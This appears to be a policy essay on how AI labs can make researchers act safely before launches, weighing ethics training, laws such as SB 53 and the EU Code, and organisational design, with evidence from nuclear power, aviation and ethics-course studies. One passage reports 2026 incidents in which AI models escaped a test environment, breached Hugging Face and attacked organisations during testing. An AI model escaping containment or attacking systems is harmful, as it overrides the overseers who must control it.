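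| Incident reports | Under the Code, within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

For a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, and California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. If launching a week early were worth $50 million to this lab, the EU fine would deter it if the chance of paying the maximum were above one in six. A single California penalty wouldn't deter it even if it were certain, although bad publicity might.

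Both laws penalise the company, so they affect the researcher on the eve of a launch only through how the lab treats its staff. If a lab promises in its framework that a committee will review any sharp change in a score, it breaks California law by ignoring one. Whether the researcher reports the change to the committee still depends on the lab's internal rules and on the researcher.

Measure 8.3 of the EU Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits labs that sign the Code to promoting "a healthy risk culture". The measure lists examples of what would indicate such a culture: leaders communicate the safety framework to staff; people can challenge decisions about risk; those who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that don't reward excessive risk-taking; anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns; and staff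 use the internal reporting channels and get an appropriate response.

Most of these indicators concern things a lab can arrange and an inspector can ask about, even though nobody can order people to hold the assumptions behind a culture. The survey is the weakest indicator because it measures safety climate, and staff who know a low score could cause legal trouble have a reason to give a high one. The record of reports is better evidence, though an empty one might mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to report a problem. The measure also presents its indicators only as examples, so a lab could argue that it has a healthy culture without meeting all of them.

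### Gaming, delay and capture

A lab can obey these laws without becoming safer. Under SB 53, a lab takes on more legal risk if its framework makes demanding promises than if it makes few or vague ones. The law limits this problem by requiring labs to publish their frameworks, which lets outsiders compare them, and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the lab made them reasonably and in good faith. None of these provisions lets the state reject a framework for being weak.

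Rules also go out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter spent nine months on it. In July 2025 they described OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. All three had successors before the Commission could enforce anything. The experts wrote the chapter for about five to 15 companies, but warned that the Act's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. They asked for reviews about every two years, emergency updates in rare cases, and 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

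In the summer of 2026, AI companies reported incidents that neither law clearly covered. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. California said that the Hugging Face breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the statute, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The California Department of Justice has nonetheless subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

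In Europe, it is unclear whether an exemption for research covers a model that escapes while its developer is testing it. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December 2026 the Commission had asked both companies for information and was preparing formal investigations. Even if the law's list of incidents has a gap, as supporters of formation could fairly say they predicted, it can still give officials a reason to ask questions, whereas people outside a lab cannot compel answers by relying on its conscience.

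Slow rules can be useful if they produce the information needed to write better ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 on these grounds. It argues that acting too early risks entrenching bad policy, while acting too late leaves people exposed. The state therefore lets companies design their own safeguards, but makes them disclose the evidence and checks it. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. Yearly review may be too slow if much harm occurs before the rules are updated.

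The last danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Companies can start by shaping the law before a regulator exists. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024, and the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower" and "very light-touch". Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened even this bill after the technology industry lobbied them. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and kept assessments of internally used models from the public. The limit on reportable incidents helps explain why the Hugging Face breach fell outside the law.

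Regulators also depend on a small pool of experts whom the labs want to hire. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people are available to write and check the rules, though they don't show that anyone's advice was biased.

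Regulatory capture is a strong reason to want well-paid inspectors and fines large enough for a lab to notice. Inspection can work when a state takes it seriously. Random workplace inspections in California, for example, reduced injuries. Capture is a much weaker reason to rely on formation instead, because a company can quickly cancel its own ethics programme but has to lobby legislators in public to soften a law.

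## The case for changing the organisation

People who want to change the organisation think that its arrangements explain conduct better than character or written rules do. For example, a researcher may have a safety concern the day before a launch. Managers decided months earlier whether the researcher can stop the launch or only email someone who can, and whether the team's bonus depends on the launch date. Everyone on the team will also remember how managers treated the last colleague whose false alarm delayed work by a day.

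The psychologist James Reason (1997) argued in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* that most effective remedies for human error are a matter for managers and regulators rather than psychologists, "since they concern the conditions under which people work". What a company rewards is one of those conditions. The oil company BP reported that its injury rates and spills fell by about 75% in the decade after 1999, yet in 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) reports that federal investigators found BP's managers had measured and rewarded "personal safety rather than process safety", which meant preventing falls and sprains rather than explosions. BP's staff could evidently make their work safer, but they did so mainly in the ways that BP measured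 and rewarded.

How an organisation treats bad news also matters. *Unsafe at any AUC* recounts how an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank. The risk department responded by changing its model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank. A lab would be doing much the same if it raised its danger threshold until the odd score passed.

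### Just culture

Harsh penalties can lead people to hide their errors, as the IAEA panel warned, but an organisation that never punished anyone would tolerate recklessness. Reason's best-known proposal, a just culture, is meant to avoid both problems. In a just culture, people share an understanding of the line "between blameless and blameworthy actions" (Reason, 2000). A researcher would be blamed for deleting the odd score, but not for the bug that caused it.

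The harder cases lie in between, as when a researcher skips the rerun because the whole team skips reruns before a launch. Punishing one person for a shared habit seems unfair, but excusing that person would reinforce the habit. Someone following Reason would look at whoever set a timetable that left no time for reruns.

Some of the best evidence that fear of blame affects reporting comes from a hospital study that set out to test something else.

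### Why better teams recorded more errors

The management scholar Amy Edmondson expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Her 1996 study, summarised in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, covered eight units at two teaching hospitals over six months. Trained investigators looked for errors by reading charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential reports. Staff separately rated their units in a survey, which 159 of 289 people returned.

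The units with better ratings had more recorded errors. The correlation between a unit's error rate and how well its nurse manager coached staff was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Edmondson attributed this to staff in the better-led units being more willing to report errors. A colleague who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and this ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. Edmondson's explanation also fits how the errors came to light. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because somebody volunteered them, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that the chart review also found.

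Later researchers called this openness psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can admit errors and raise doubts without punishment. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that it belongs to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than a whole organisation. A lab's average survey score could therefore hide a testing team in which nobody dares to speak up.

Edmondson studied only eight units and could not separate the errors that people made from the errors that were discovered. Later findings are mixed. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* reviewed six studies of medication errors, and in four of them better safety attitudes were associated with fewer errors. *Psychological safety and patient safety*, another review, describes a study of cancer radiotherapy in which professions with less psychological safety used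 the reporting system more.

Reported error counts can mislead even if Edmondson's explanation is only partly right. Suppose one team makes 20 errors and reports 16, while another makes 40 and reports eight. The first team looks twice as bad, although it made half as many errors. A lab that rewarded low counts would be rewarding teams for not reporting errors. It could learn more by planting faults in its test code and seeing what share each team reports, because it would know how many there were to find.

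Surveys don't solve the problem either. In March 2010, reviewers surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and judged it "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management, although 46% of those surveyed thought that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting danger. The rig's well blew out the following month, killing 11 people. The answer about reprisals should have worried anyone relying on the crew to report problems.

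### Reliable organisations and normal accidents

Some organisations do dangerous work with unusually few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, and Reason describes them as "constantly preoccupied with the possibility of failure". They investigate small irregularities, give people overlapping duties so that they can check one another, and make clear who decides. Some teams also hold a premortem, in which members imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. This makes it easier to voice doubts. But researchers picked these organisations for their good records, and less reliable ones may do many of the same things, so the practices may matter less than they seem to.

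Software companies have a version of this called site reliability engineering. A company that wants a service to work 99.9% of the time allows itself about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once failures have used up that budget, engineers can delay new features. Managers can often overrule them but must account for it afterwards. An AI lab could likewise forbid launches after an unexplained jump in a score, and require any executive who overrides the ban to explain why in writing. The researcher would then apply a decision that senior people had already made, which takes less courage than asking them to make it at midnight. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns, however, that the method depends on leaders committing to reliability in advance. Companies have a business reason to do that, because they lose customers when their services fail.

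The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good organisation could be enough to prevent accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and in which one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. Adding safeguards makes such a system more complicated, which creates new ways for it to fail. Perrow concluded that people shouldn't build such a system if an accident would be catastrophic.

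*Beyond Normal Accidents* replies that Perrow considered only one kind of engineering solution, redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard. A lab worried that a model will escape onto the internet could test it on computers with no connection, instead of adding a second monitor to watch the first. That makes the system safer and simpler, though it won't help with a product that needs the internet.

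Perrow's argument applies much better to a large group of AI agents acting faster than staff can follow than it does to a launch, which can wait a day because only the schedule makes it urgent. If he is right about such groups of agents, the important decision is whether to build them, and even a well-run testing team doesn't make that decision.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and part of a reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had failed 11 times elsewhere, but the industry hadn't shared the lesson. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, also write that the regulations were so extensive that operators sometimes wrongly believed a plant was completely safe if it met them.

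That December, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant. Its work on training is a way of forming people. INPO accredits each company's training programmes every two years, and its inspectors watch staff handle exercises in a simulator. It also tells people what their role requires of them and discourages box-ticking.

The inspections combine formation with an institutional norm. In 2011, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, about 20 people inspected each site for two weeks every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff from other companies who joined for that inspection. The visitors took what they learned back to their own plants. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the heads of all 26 nuclear companies privately and read out a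 grade for every site, from 1 (best) to 5. Anyone whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot.

Penalties backed the norm. Sites with top grades paid lower insurance premiums, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and letters. Eventually the NRC ordered a shutdown, an industry panel condemned the company's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs. It seems that peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom without the regulator, although Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to executives' involvement and private peer review rather than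 to federal authority.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees calls the system communitarian regulation. After Three Mile Island, the companies knew that an accident at the worst plant could ruin them all, so each had a reason to care how the others behaved. Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews, which makes the book good evidence of how people in the industry understood the change, but weaker evidence of how much safer INPO made the plants.

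US reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% by the late 2000s, and automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer. But every US nuclear company belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group, and regulation changed in the same period. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit for the improvement to protesters, regulations and enforcement. James Ellis, INPO's former head, calls self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

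The improvements also partly paid for themselves, because a plant that runs more sells more electricity. Blandford and May found that the industry adopted lessons that made operations efficient more often than lessons that required spending money now to avoid an uncertain disaster. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, workers discovered that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The lid had been six inches thick, but in places only three-eighths of an inch of steel lining remained. Nobody had acted on several signs of corrosion, probably because the company put production first. The company, the NRC and INPO had all failed, and prosecutors later charged two former employees and a contractor over a cover-up.

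The chemical industry, by contrast, set up its Responsible Care programme after the 1984 Bhopal disaster. According to Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, the programme protected members' share prices when another company had an accident, but it didn't improve members' performance. Another Tuck article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, concludes that effective programmes above all need a direct way to punish members that don't comply. If AI labs set up their own INPO, they would probably need a regulator or insurers to back it.

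### Aviation

In aviation, crew resource management trains crews to share information, question one another and speak up to the captain. This is formation, because crews practise together until a challenge from a junior colleague seems normal. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, some kinds of team training can substantially improve safety when they help people overcome hierarchy and give them a shared understanding of what is happening. It is hard to tell how many crashes crew resource management prevented, because crashes are rare and airlines improved their aircraft and procedures over the same decades.

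Confidential reporting relies on a rule, but one that limits punishment. After the investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed poor sharing of information, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, invited people to report safety problems. It soon handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which removes the names before passing on what it learns. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains what a pilot gains. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

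- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The ten-day limit gives even a selfish pilot a reason to report. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude may not know whether anybody noticed. Reporting carries little risk, because the FAA can't use the report against the pilot, but a pilot who misses the deadline has no protection if somebody did notice.

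The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA. This is good evidence that reporters can trust the promise, but not that the system has made flying safer. A rise in reports wouldn't settle that either, since it could mean more danger or more candour. The design would still suit AI labs, where a researcher may be the only person who knows about a mistake. Few researchers would confess to the people who set their pay, so the labs would need an outside body to run the system, as NASA does.

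### Boeing's safety culture on paper

Boeing's case shows that a company can adopt the right vocabulary and achieve little by it. According to Senator Cantwell's office (2024), the FAA required Boeing in a 2015 settlement to set up a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks. Boeing also adopted Reason's five components of a safety culture: reporting, just, flexible, learning and informed cultures. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered a review by outside experts.

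The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and drew on seven surveys and over 250 interviews. It found that Boeing's written procedures matched international standards, but they were complicated and kept changing, and not all employees understood their part in them. It also found that the company had implemented Reason's components of a safety culture inadequately and confusingly. The Air Current quotes the panel as saying that Boeing's documents "did not provide objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety".

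The panel's most telling finding was that Boeing managers could still retaliate against the employees who check aircraft on the FAA's behalf, through salaries and the rankings that decide who goes on furlough. Boeing had reorganised these employees' management to protect their independence, and the panel thought this had helped. But an employee who knows that managers can retaliate has little reason to trust what the company says about just culture. The panel wasn't investigating particular accidents, so its report can't show that fear of retaliation caused one. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, most of which were for Boeing.

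Supporters of organisational change can easily explain Boeing's failure, because the company changed its documents more than it changed who had power over whom. But the case is also a problem for them. Reason wrote, in a passage the panel quotes, that an organisation can "socially engineer" a safety culture by making its components and assembling them, and Boeing had a list of the components. *Unsafe at any AUC* warned in July 2026 against trying to install a culture, which applies directly to this approach. Its example is appointing an official critic. In experiments, devil's advocates have had limited effects when colleagues regard the dissent as a formality, and a critic without independence or influence may only make a decision look well examined.

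Reason might have mostly agreed, since he also wrote that a safety culture emerges gradually from practical measures that people apply persistently and successfully. A lab can't create trust directly, but it can stop managers from setting the pay of people who block their launches, and keep to that rule when a block is expensive. Engineers had permission to object before the Challenger launch, but *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that such permission changes little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat certain objections as decisive.

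### Where the three positions part

Someone who believes in forming people, enforcing rules or changing organisations can find support in both industries, because nuclear power and aviation did all three at once. To choose between them, a lab would need answers to four questions:

1. Does teaching change conduct? Supporters of formation need it to change what people do, and not just what they know or say. The best test would compare trained and untrained people who face the same real choice without knowing that anyone is watching.

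2. Does the change last under pressure? A researcher may report anomalies faithfully in a quiet month and stop when a launch is close. Supporters of formation expect a well-formed habit to survive the deadline, while their critics would rather move the deadline.

3. Does formation beat enforcement? It could change conduct and still be a poor use of money if an audit changed it more, or it could be worth paying for because it makes the audit work better. Answering this requires a comparison of the two, separately and together, which neither industry provides.

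4. Does it work when the employer's interest points the other way? Nuclear companies earned more when their plants ran reliably, and airlines lose passengers after a crash. An AI lab that delays a launch loses money immediately, while the harm it prevents might have fallen mostly on other people, years later. Supporters of formation have to show that people will still act well when doing so costs their employer money. Supporters of organisational change have to explain why an employer would give staff the power to do it.

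## Do ethics courses, codes and oaths change conduct?

Researchers have evaluated ethics courses many times, but most studies can't show whether the courses change conduct because they measure only what people know or say. Only a few measure what people do, such as what they buy for lunch, how they advise a client or how much income they declare. People usually learn something from the courses, but the effects tend to shrink as the measure gets closer to conduct. The most important exception comes from finance, where people can make money by behaving badly.

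### What people learn

In a meta-analysis, Antes and colleagues (2009) combined the results of 26 evaluations of ethics programmes for scientists and found a modest benefit overall. A later meta-analysis by Watts and colleagues (2017) covered 66 studies with about 10,000 trainees and concluded that programmes had become considerably more effective since 2000. But Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) point out in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* that Watts and colleagues did not try to measure behaviour, because almost all the studies had measured moral reasoning, attitudes or knowledge of standards instead.

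Many of the tests are also poor. *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (Van Loon, Crean and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 162 articles from 1990 to early 2023. Only 46 involved a test that its authors described as validated, meaning someone had checked whether it measures what it is meant to. The reviewers found 15 tests that dealt with research practice and had some evidence behind them, and they judged that evidence strong for three. Nobody had reported checking whether people get similar scores when they take any of the 15 tests twice, or comparing the scores with a related performance, such as whether people who know the rules of citation cite correctly.

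A lab would learn little from these tests about whether its staff would speak up. Five cover dealing with misconduct, mostly by having people say what they would do or choose the best response in an invented case. None covers protection for whistleblowers.

Retraction Watch's *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?* (2016) interviews two researchers who worked on an earlier review. They complained that some studies gave the number and length of the training sessions but nothing about the curriculum, so nobody else could have taught the course even if it had clearly worked. The reviewers did find that training on plagiarism seemed more effective than general training in research integrity. Plagiarism is a much narrower subject, and a teacher can show students exactly what it looks like.

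The style of teaching seems to matter too. In *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues analysed 75 results from 30 studies. People learned ethical standards better when they discussed them and applied them to practical problems. Across outcomes, the most successful courses got learners emotionally involved in working out what to do. This somewhat supports the idea that people learn good conduct by practising it. But nobody assigned the teaching methods at random, so these courses may have worked better because teachers who design vivid exercises are better teachers.

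Ethics instruction looks less effective in business. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (Waples and colleagues, 2009) found that 25 programmes had a minimal effect on ethical perceptions, awareness and behaviour. A later meta-analysis, *What is working, what is not, and what we need to know*, found that focused workshops for professionals did especially well, but also found considerable problems with many of the measures.

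### What people come to care about

An ethics course may last a few hours, and the rest of a four-year engineering degree can weaken its effect. The sociologist Erin Cech (2014) followed more than 300 engineering students at four US colleges and found that their concern for public welfare declined during their studies. They placed less importance on their ethical responsibilities and on understanding the consequences of technology. Students whose programmes emphasised these things cared more about them.

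This fits the worry about the hidden curriculum, since students notice what their department treats as real engineering. But Cech measured attitudes, and students may become less idealistic about their careers without becoming more willing to cut corners. Students who already care about public welfare may also be more likely to notice when a programme emphasises it.

Some computer science departments teach ethics inside technical courses, to avoid suggesting that it is somebody else's subject. At the University of Toronto, Horton and colleagues (2022) found that such lessons increased students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with ethical questions. Again, these findings rely on what students said about themselves soon after the lessons.

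*Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* cites evidence that research-ethics training can make people overconfident about their ability to handle problems and about how ethical they are. The paper also tested an intervention to discourage practices such as leaving out inconvenient data. The intervention failed, and if anything it seemed to encourage researchers to rationalise what they did. The paper suggests that reforming scientists' workplaces might be a better approach than trying to reform the scientists.

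### What scientists admit to

A survey can get a little closer to conduct by asking people what they have done. Anderson and colleagues (2007), in *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research have...*, used a 2002 survey of researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health, which 1,479 early-career and 1,768 mid-career scientists answered. They compared eight kinds of problematic behaviour in scientists who had received ethics training and those who hadn't, adjusting for gender, field and type of degree.

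Early-career scientists with training were more likely to report problems in how they handled data. Mid-career scientists who had studied ethics both in a separate course and in their other courses were less likely to report cutting corners, misusing funds or breaking policies.

Early-career scientists were less likely to say they had misbehaved if their mentors had advised them on ethics and research or had supported them personally. They were more likely to say so if the mentoring had been about finances and professional survival. A senior colleague who explains how to get ahead may also explain which rules people ignore. If a lab pairs each new researcher with an experienced one, what they talk about could matter more than the pairing itself.

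LabOnline's *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007) reports Anderson's summary that instruction makes people familiar with policies but has little effect on their attitudes or later misconduct. The article's headline greatly overstates the survey's findings. Trained scientists may recognise their own lapses better and admit them more willingly, and universities may have given more training to groups that already had problems. About half the scientists didn't reply. The researchers also tested many combinations of training, mentoring and behaviour, so a few of the associations could easily be due to chance.

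### Ethics professors

If studying ethics made people behave better, one might expect those who have studied it most to behave better than their peers. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) gathered every measure they knew of that compared philosophers who specialise in ethics with other professors. Many of these measures record what people did when they didn't know they were being studied. For one, the researchers emailed professors, posing as students, and counted the replies.

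| Conduct | Ethicists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed books in their field missing or over a year overdue | 8.5% | 5.7% |
| No reply to a student's email | 38% | 41% |
| Spoke at a conference with no record of paying the fee | 26% | 24% |
| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% |
| Average of 17 measures | 30.1% | 31.0% |

The difference in the last row is far too small to distinguish from chance. Professors in German-speaking countries later showed much the same pattern, except that ethicists there were more likely to be vegetarian.

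The ethicists did hold stricter views. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reports a survey of the opinions and habits of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. The groups differed much less in what they said they had eaten for dinner. On charity, 66% of ethicists and 42% of other philosophers said they gave away at least 3% of their income. But when the researchers promised some people a $10 donation to charity for returning the survey, the other philosophers' response rate rose from 59% to 67%, while the ethicists' rate did not change.

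Some of these measures are weak. The people who lose ethics books may be students, and many of the acts are trivial. We also don't know how the ethicists would have behaved in another career. If ethics attracts people who worry about their own conduct, it might have improved them without making them any better than their colleagues. Above all, an ethicist's job is to analyse moral arguments, which requires no more practice of honesty or courage than a chemist's job does. The results are a good reason not to expect much from a lab's lectures on moral theory, but they are weaker evidence against the kind of formation Aristotle had in mind, in which people become honest or courageous by acting that way.

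### Lunch after a lesson on meat

Students who choose to study ethics may already differ from those who don't, and an experiment can account for this. The earlier research that Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* consisted of two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of economics students' donations to student charities. Together they suggested no overall effect, but four studies are too few to settle the question.

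Schwitzgebel then tested this with two other philosophers, Cokelet and Singer. They thought that a class on the ethics of eating meat would lead students to buy less of it, and Schwitzgebel thought it wouldn't. Their study included 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, in 2017. Half the discussion groups read a ten-page article against eating meat and debated it for 50 minutes. The others did the same with an article on giving to charity. Students in the meat groups could also watch a short film with footage from factory farms.

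The researchers later obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students, which showed that Schwitzgebel was wrong. In 2019 the same three philosophers ran a second study at the same university, this time showing the film in only about half the groups. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023) reports the results. The table gives the share of purchases of $4.99 or more, usually full meals, that contained meat.

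| Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, studied meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2017, studied charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2019, studied meat with the film | 51% | 37% |
| 2019, studied meat without the film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019, not on the courses | 52% | 53% |

In 2017, one article and one discussion led students to buy about a seventh fewer meals with meat. That is a surprisingly large effect for an hour's teaching, but it is harder to say what caused it. All the 2017 meat groups had vegetarian teaching assistants who knew the study's purpose, so students may have been following a person they liked rather than an argument. In 2019 most of the assistants ate meat, but only 113 of the students who took the class left usable receipts. Among students who did not see the film, the fall in meat purchases was barely statistically significant across purchases of every size, and could be due to chance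 when only larger purchases are counted.

The film had no detectable effect on students' stated opinions. After the class, 51% of those who had seen it and 56% of those who hadn't agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. But the students who had seen it may have changed their purchases more than the others did. In the 2017 study, too, students' stated plans to avoid factory-farmed meat were only weakly related to what they bought. A lab that judged its training by a questionnaire could easily keep the version that does less to change conduct.

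Other people in the room may also have influenced students. At the end of each 2019 class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid meat for 24 hours. The share who did so ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. One assistant described how a student stood up and announced they would take the pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Similarly, if one person on a testing team says they would hold a launch, it may be much easier for the next person to say so.

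It isn't clear how long such effects last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had hoped to follow students for a year or more, but the pandemic prevented it. They describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues (2020) with 215 economics students at Occidental College in California, half of whom heard a talk on how meat affects the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. But Jalil and colleagues (2023), who followed purchases for longer, reported that the talk reduced meat consumption for three years.

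These experiments provide good evidence that teaching can change conduct, which is more than sceptics expected. But the change was easy to make. A student who picks the vegetarian burger pays about the same, needs nobody's permission and annoys no one, whereas a researcher who delays a launch may damage their career.

### The exam for investment advisers

Financial advisers are a harder test, because they can profit from misleading their clients. In the US, many of them have to pass an exam on technical material and on rules and ethics, including the duty to put an investor's interests before their own. In 2010 the exam changed to cover less on rules and ethics and more technical material. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) used this change in *Can ethics be taught?* to find out whether what advisers had studied affected how they later behaved.

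According to Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019), the researchers studied nearly 1.2 million advisers and financial representatives. They compared advisers who worked for the same employer, in the same place and year, but had passed different versions of the exam. This comparison bears on the dispute between formation and organisational change because two advisers in the same office have much the same bosses, targets and temptations, so those things can't easily explain a difference between them.

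Advisers who had passed the older exam, which covered more rules and ethics, were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct than those who had passed the newer one. The researchers think the exam affected what advisers considered acceptable, and that knowledge of particular rules and differences in who chose to qualify don't fully explain the result. Sutherland suggested in an MIT Sloan press release that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and feel worse about misconduct.

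This evidence has two main limitations. Advisers were not randomly assigned to the exams, and those who passed the older version had qualified earlier, so the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to the ethics questions. Researchers can also count only misconduct that was detected. If studying the rules taught some advisers how to avoid getting caught, the exam would seem more effective than it was.

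Even with those doubts, this is the best evidence here that teaching can change conduct at work when money is at stake. It doesn't show that teaching can replace rules. The advisers had to study to get a licence, much of what they studied was law, and they knew they could lose the licence for breaking it. Here, a compliance regime seems to have produced some formation. A regulator could similarly require the people who run dangerous-capability tests on AI to pass an exam, though it would first have to decide what a good tester needs to know.

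Kowaleski and colleagues also found that the advisers who had studied more ethics were more likely to leave employers caught up in scandals, and that such departures predicted further scandals. This suggests that the training affected what people would put up with, and that outsiders can learn something about an employer from who is leaving. But an employer that loses its more scrupulous staff has fewer people left to object. If formation mainly teaches researchers when to resign, it could leave the worst lab with less scrupulous staff.

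### Codes of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, has had a code of ethics for decades. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a set of 11 short stories, each about an ethical decision at work. They told some participants to consider the ACM code when answering and didn't mention it to the others. The code made no statistically significant difference to the decisions.

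With 168 participants, the researchers could have missed a small effect, and nobody's job depended on the answers. But a made-up case is about as favourable a test as a code will get, because the participants had time to think, no manager was pressing them, and someone had just reminded them of the code. If the code doesn't change their answers under those conditions, there is little reason to expect a researcher working late to think about it. The AI developers whom Griffin and colleagues interviewed didn't mention codes.

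A code might still help someone who has already decided to refuse. It is easier to tell a manager "I can't sign this off, because our code says two people have to see the result" than "I don't trust this result". McNamara and colleagues didn't test that, and the code would need a rule that specific.

### Oaths and rings

Unlike a code, an oath is something people say or sign themselves. For several years, the best-known evidence that this makes people more honest was a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues. It reported that people answered a form more honestly if they signed at the top before filling it in than if they signed at the bottom. One of its experiments used mileage figures from customers of a car insurer. In 2020 the same researchers and others reported that they couldn't reproduce the effect. The following year, the bloggers at Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated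 the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper, so training courses that still recommend signing at the top are relying on a discredited result.

Better evidence on oaths themselves has since appeared. Zickfeld, Ścigała, Elbæk and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, asked 44 expert researchers to propose and select oaths, ending up with 21. Then 21,506 people in the UK and US played an online game in which they could make more money by evading tax. Some took one of the oaths first and others took none.

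Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 had no clear effect. If none of them worked, we would expect only about one to pass the usual statistical test by luck, so this is strong evidence that some oaths work in such a game. The experts failed to predict which oaths would do best, although they did better than laypeople, so a lab's lawyers or ethics team probably couldn't tell a good oath from a useless one just by reading it.

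This game is a better test than a questionnaire because honesty cost the participants money. But the sums were small, the participants chose soon after taking the oath, and nobody they knew was watching or hoping they would cheat. The researchers, quoted in the BPS Research Digest, call oaths "low-key, cost-effective interventions", which seems fair when the temptation comes soon after the promise. At a lab, a researcher might take an oath on the first day and not encounter an odd score until two years later.

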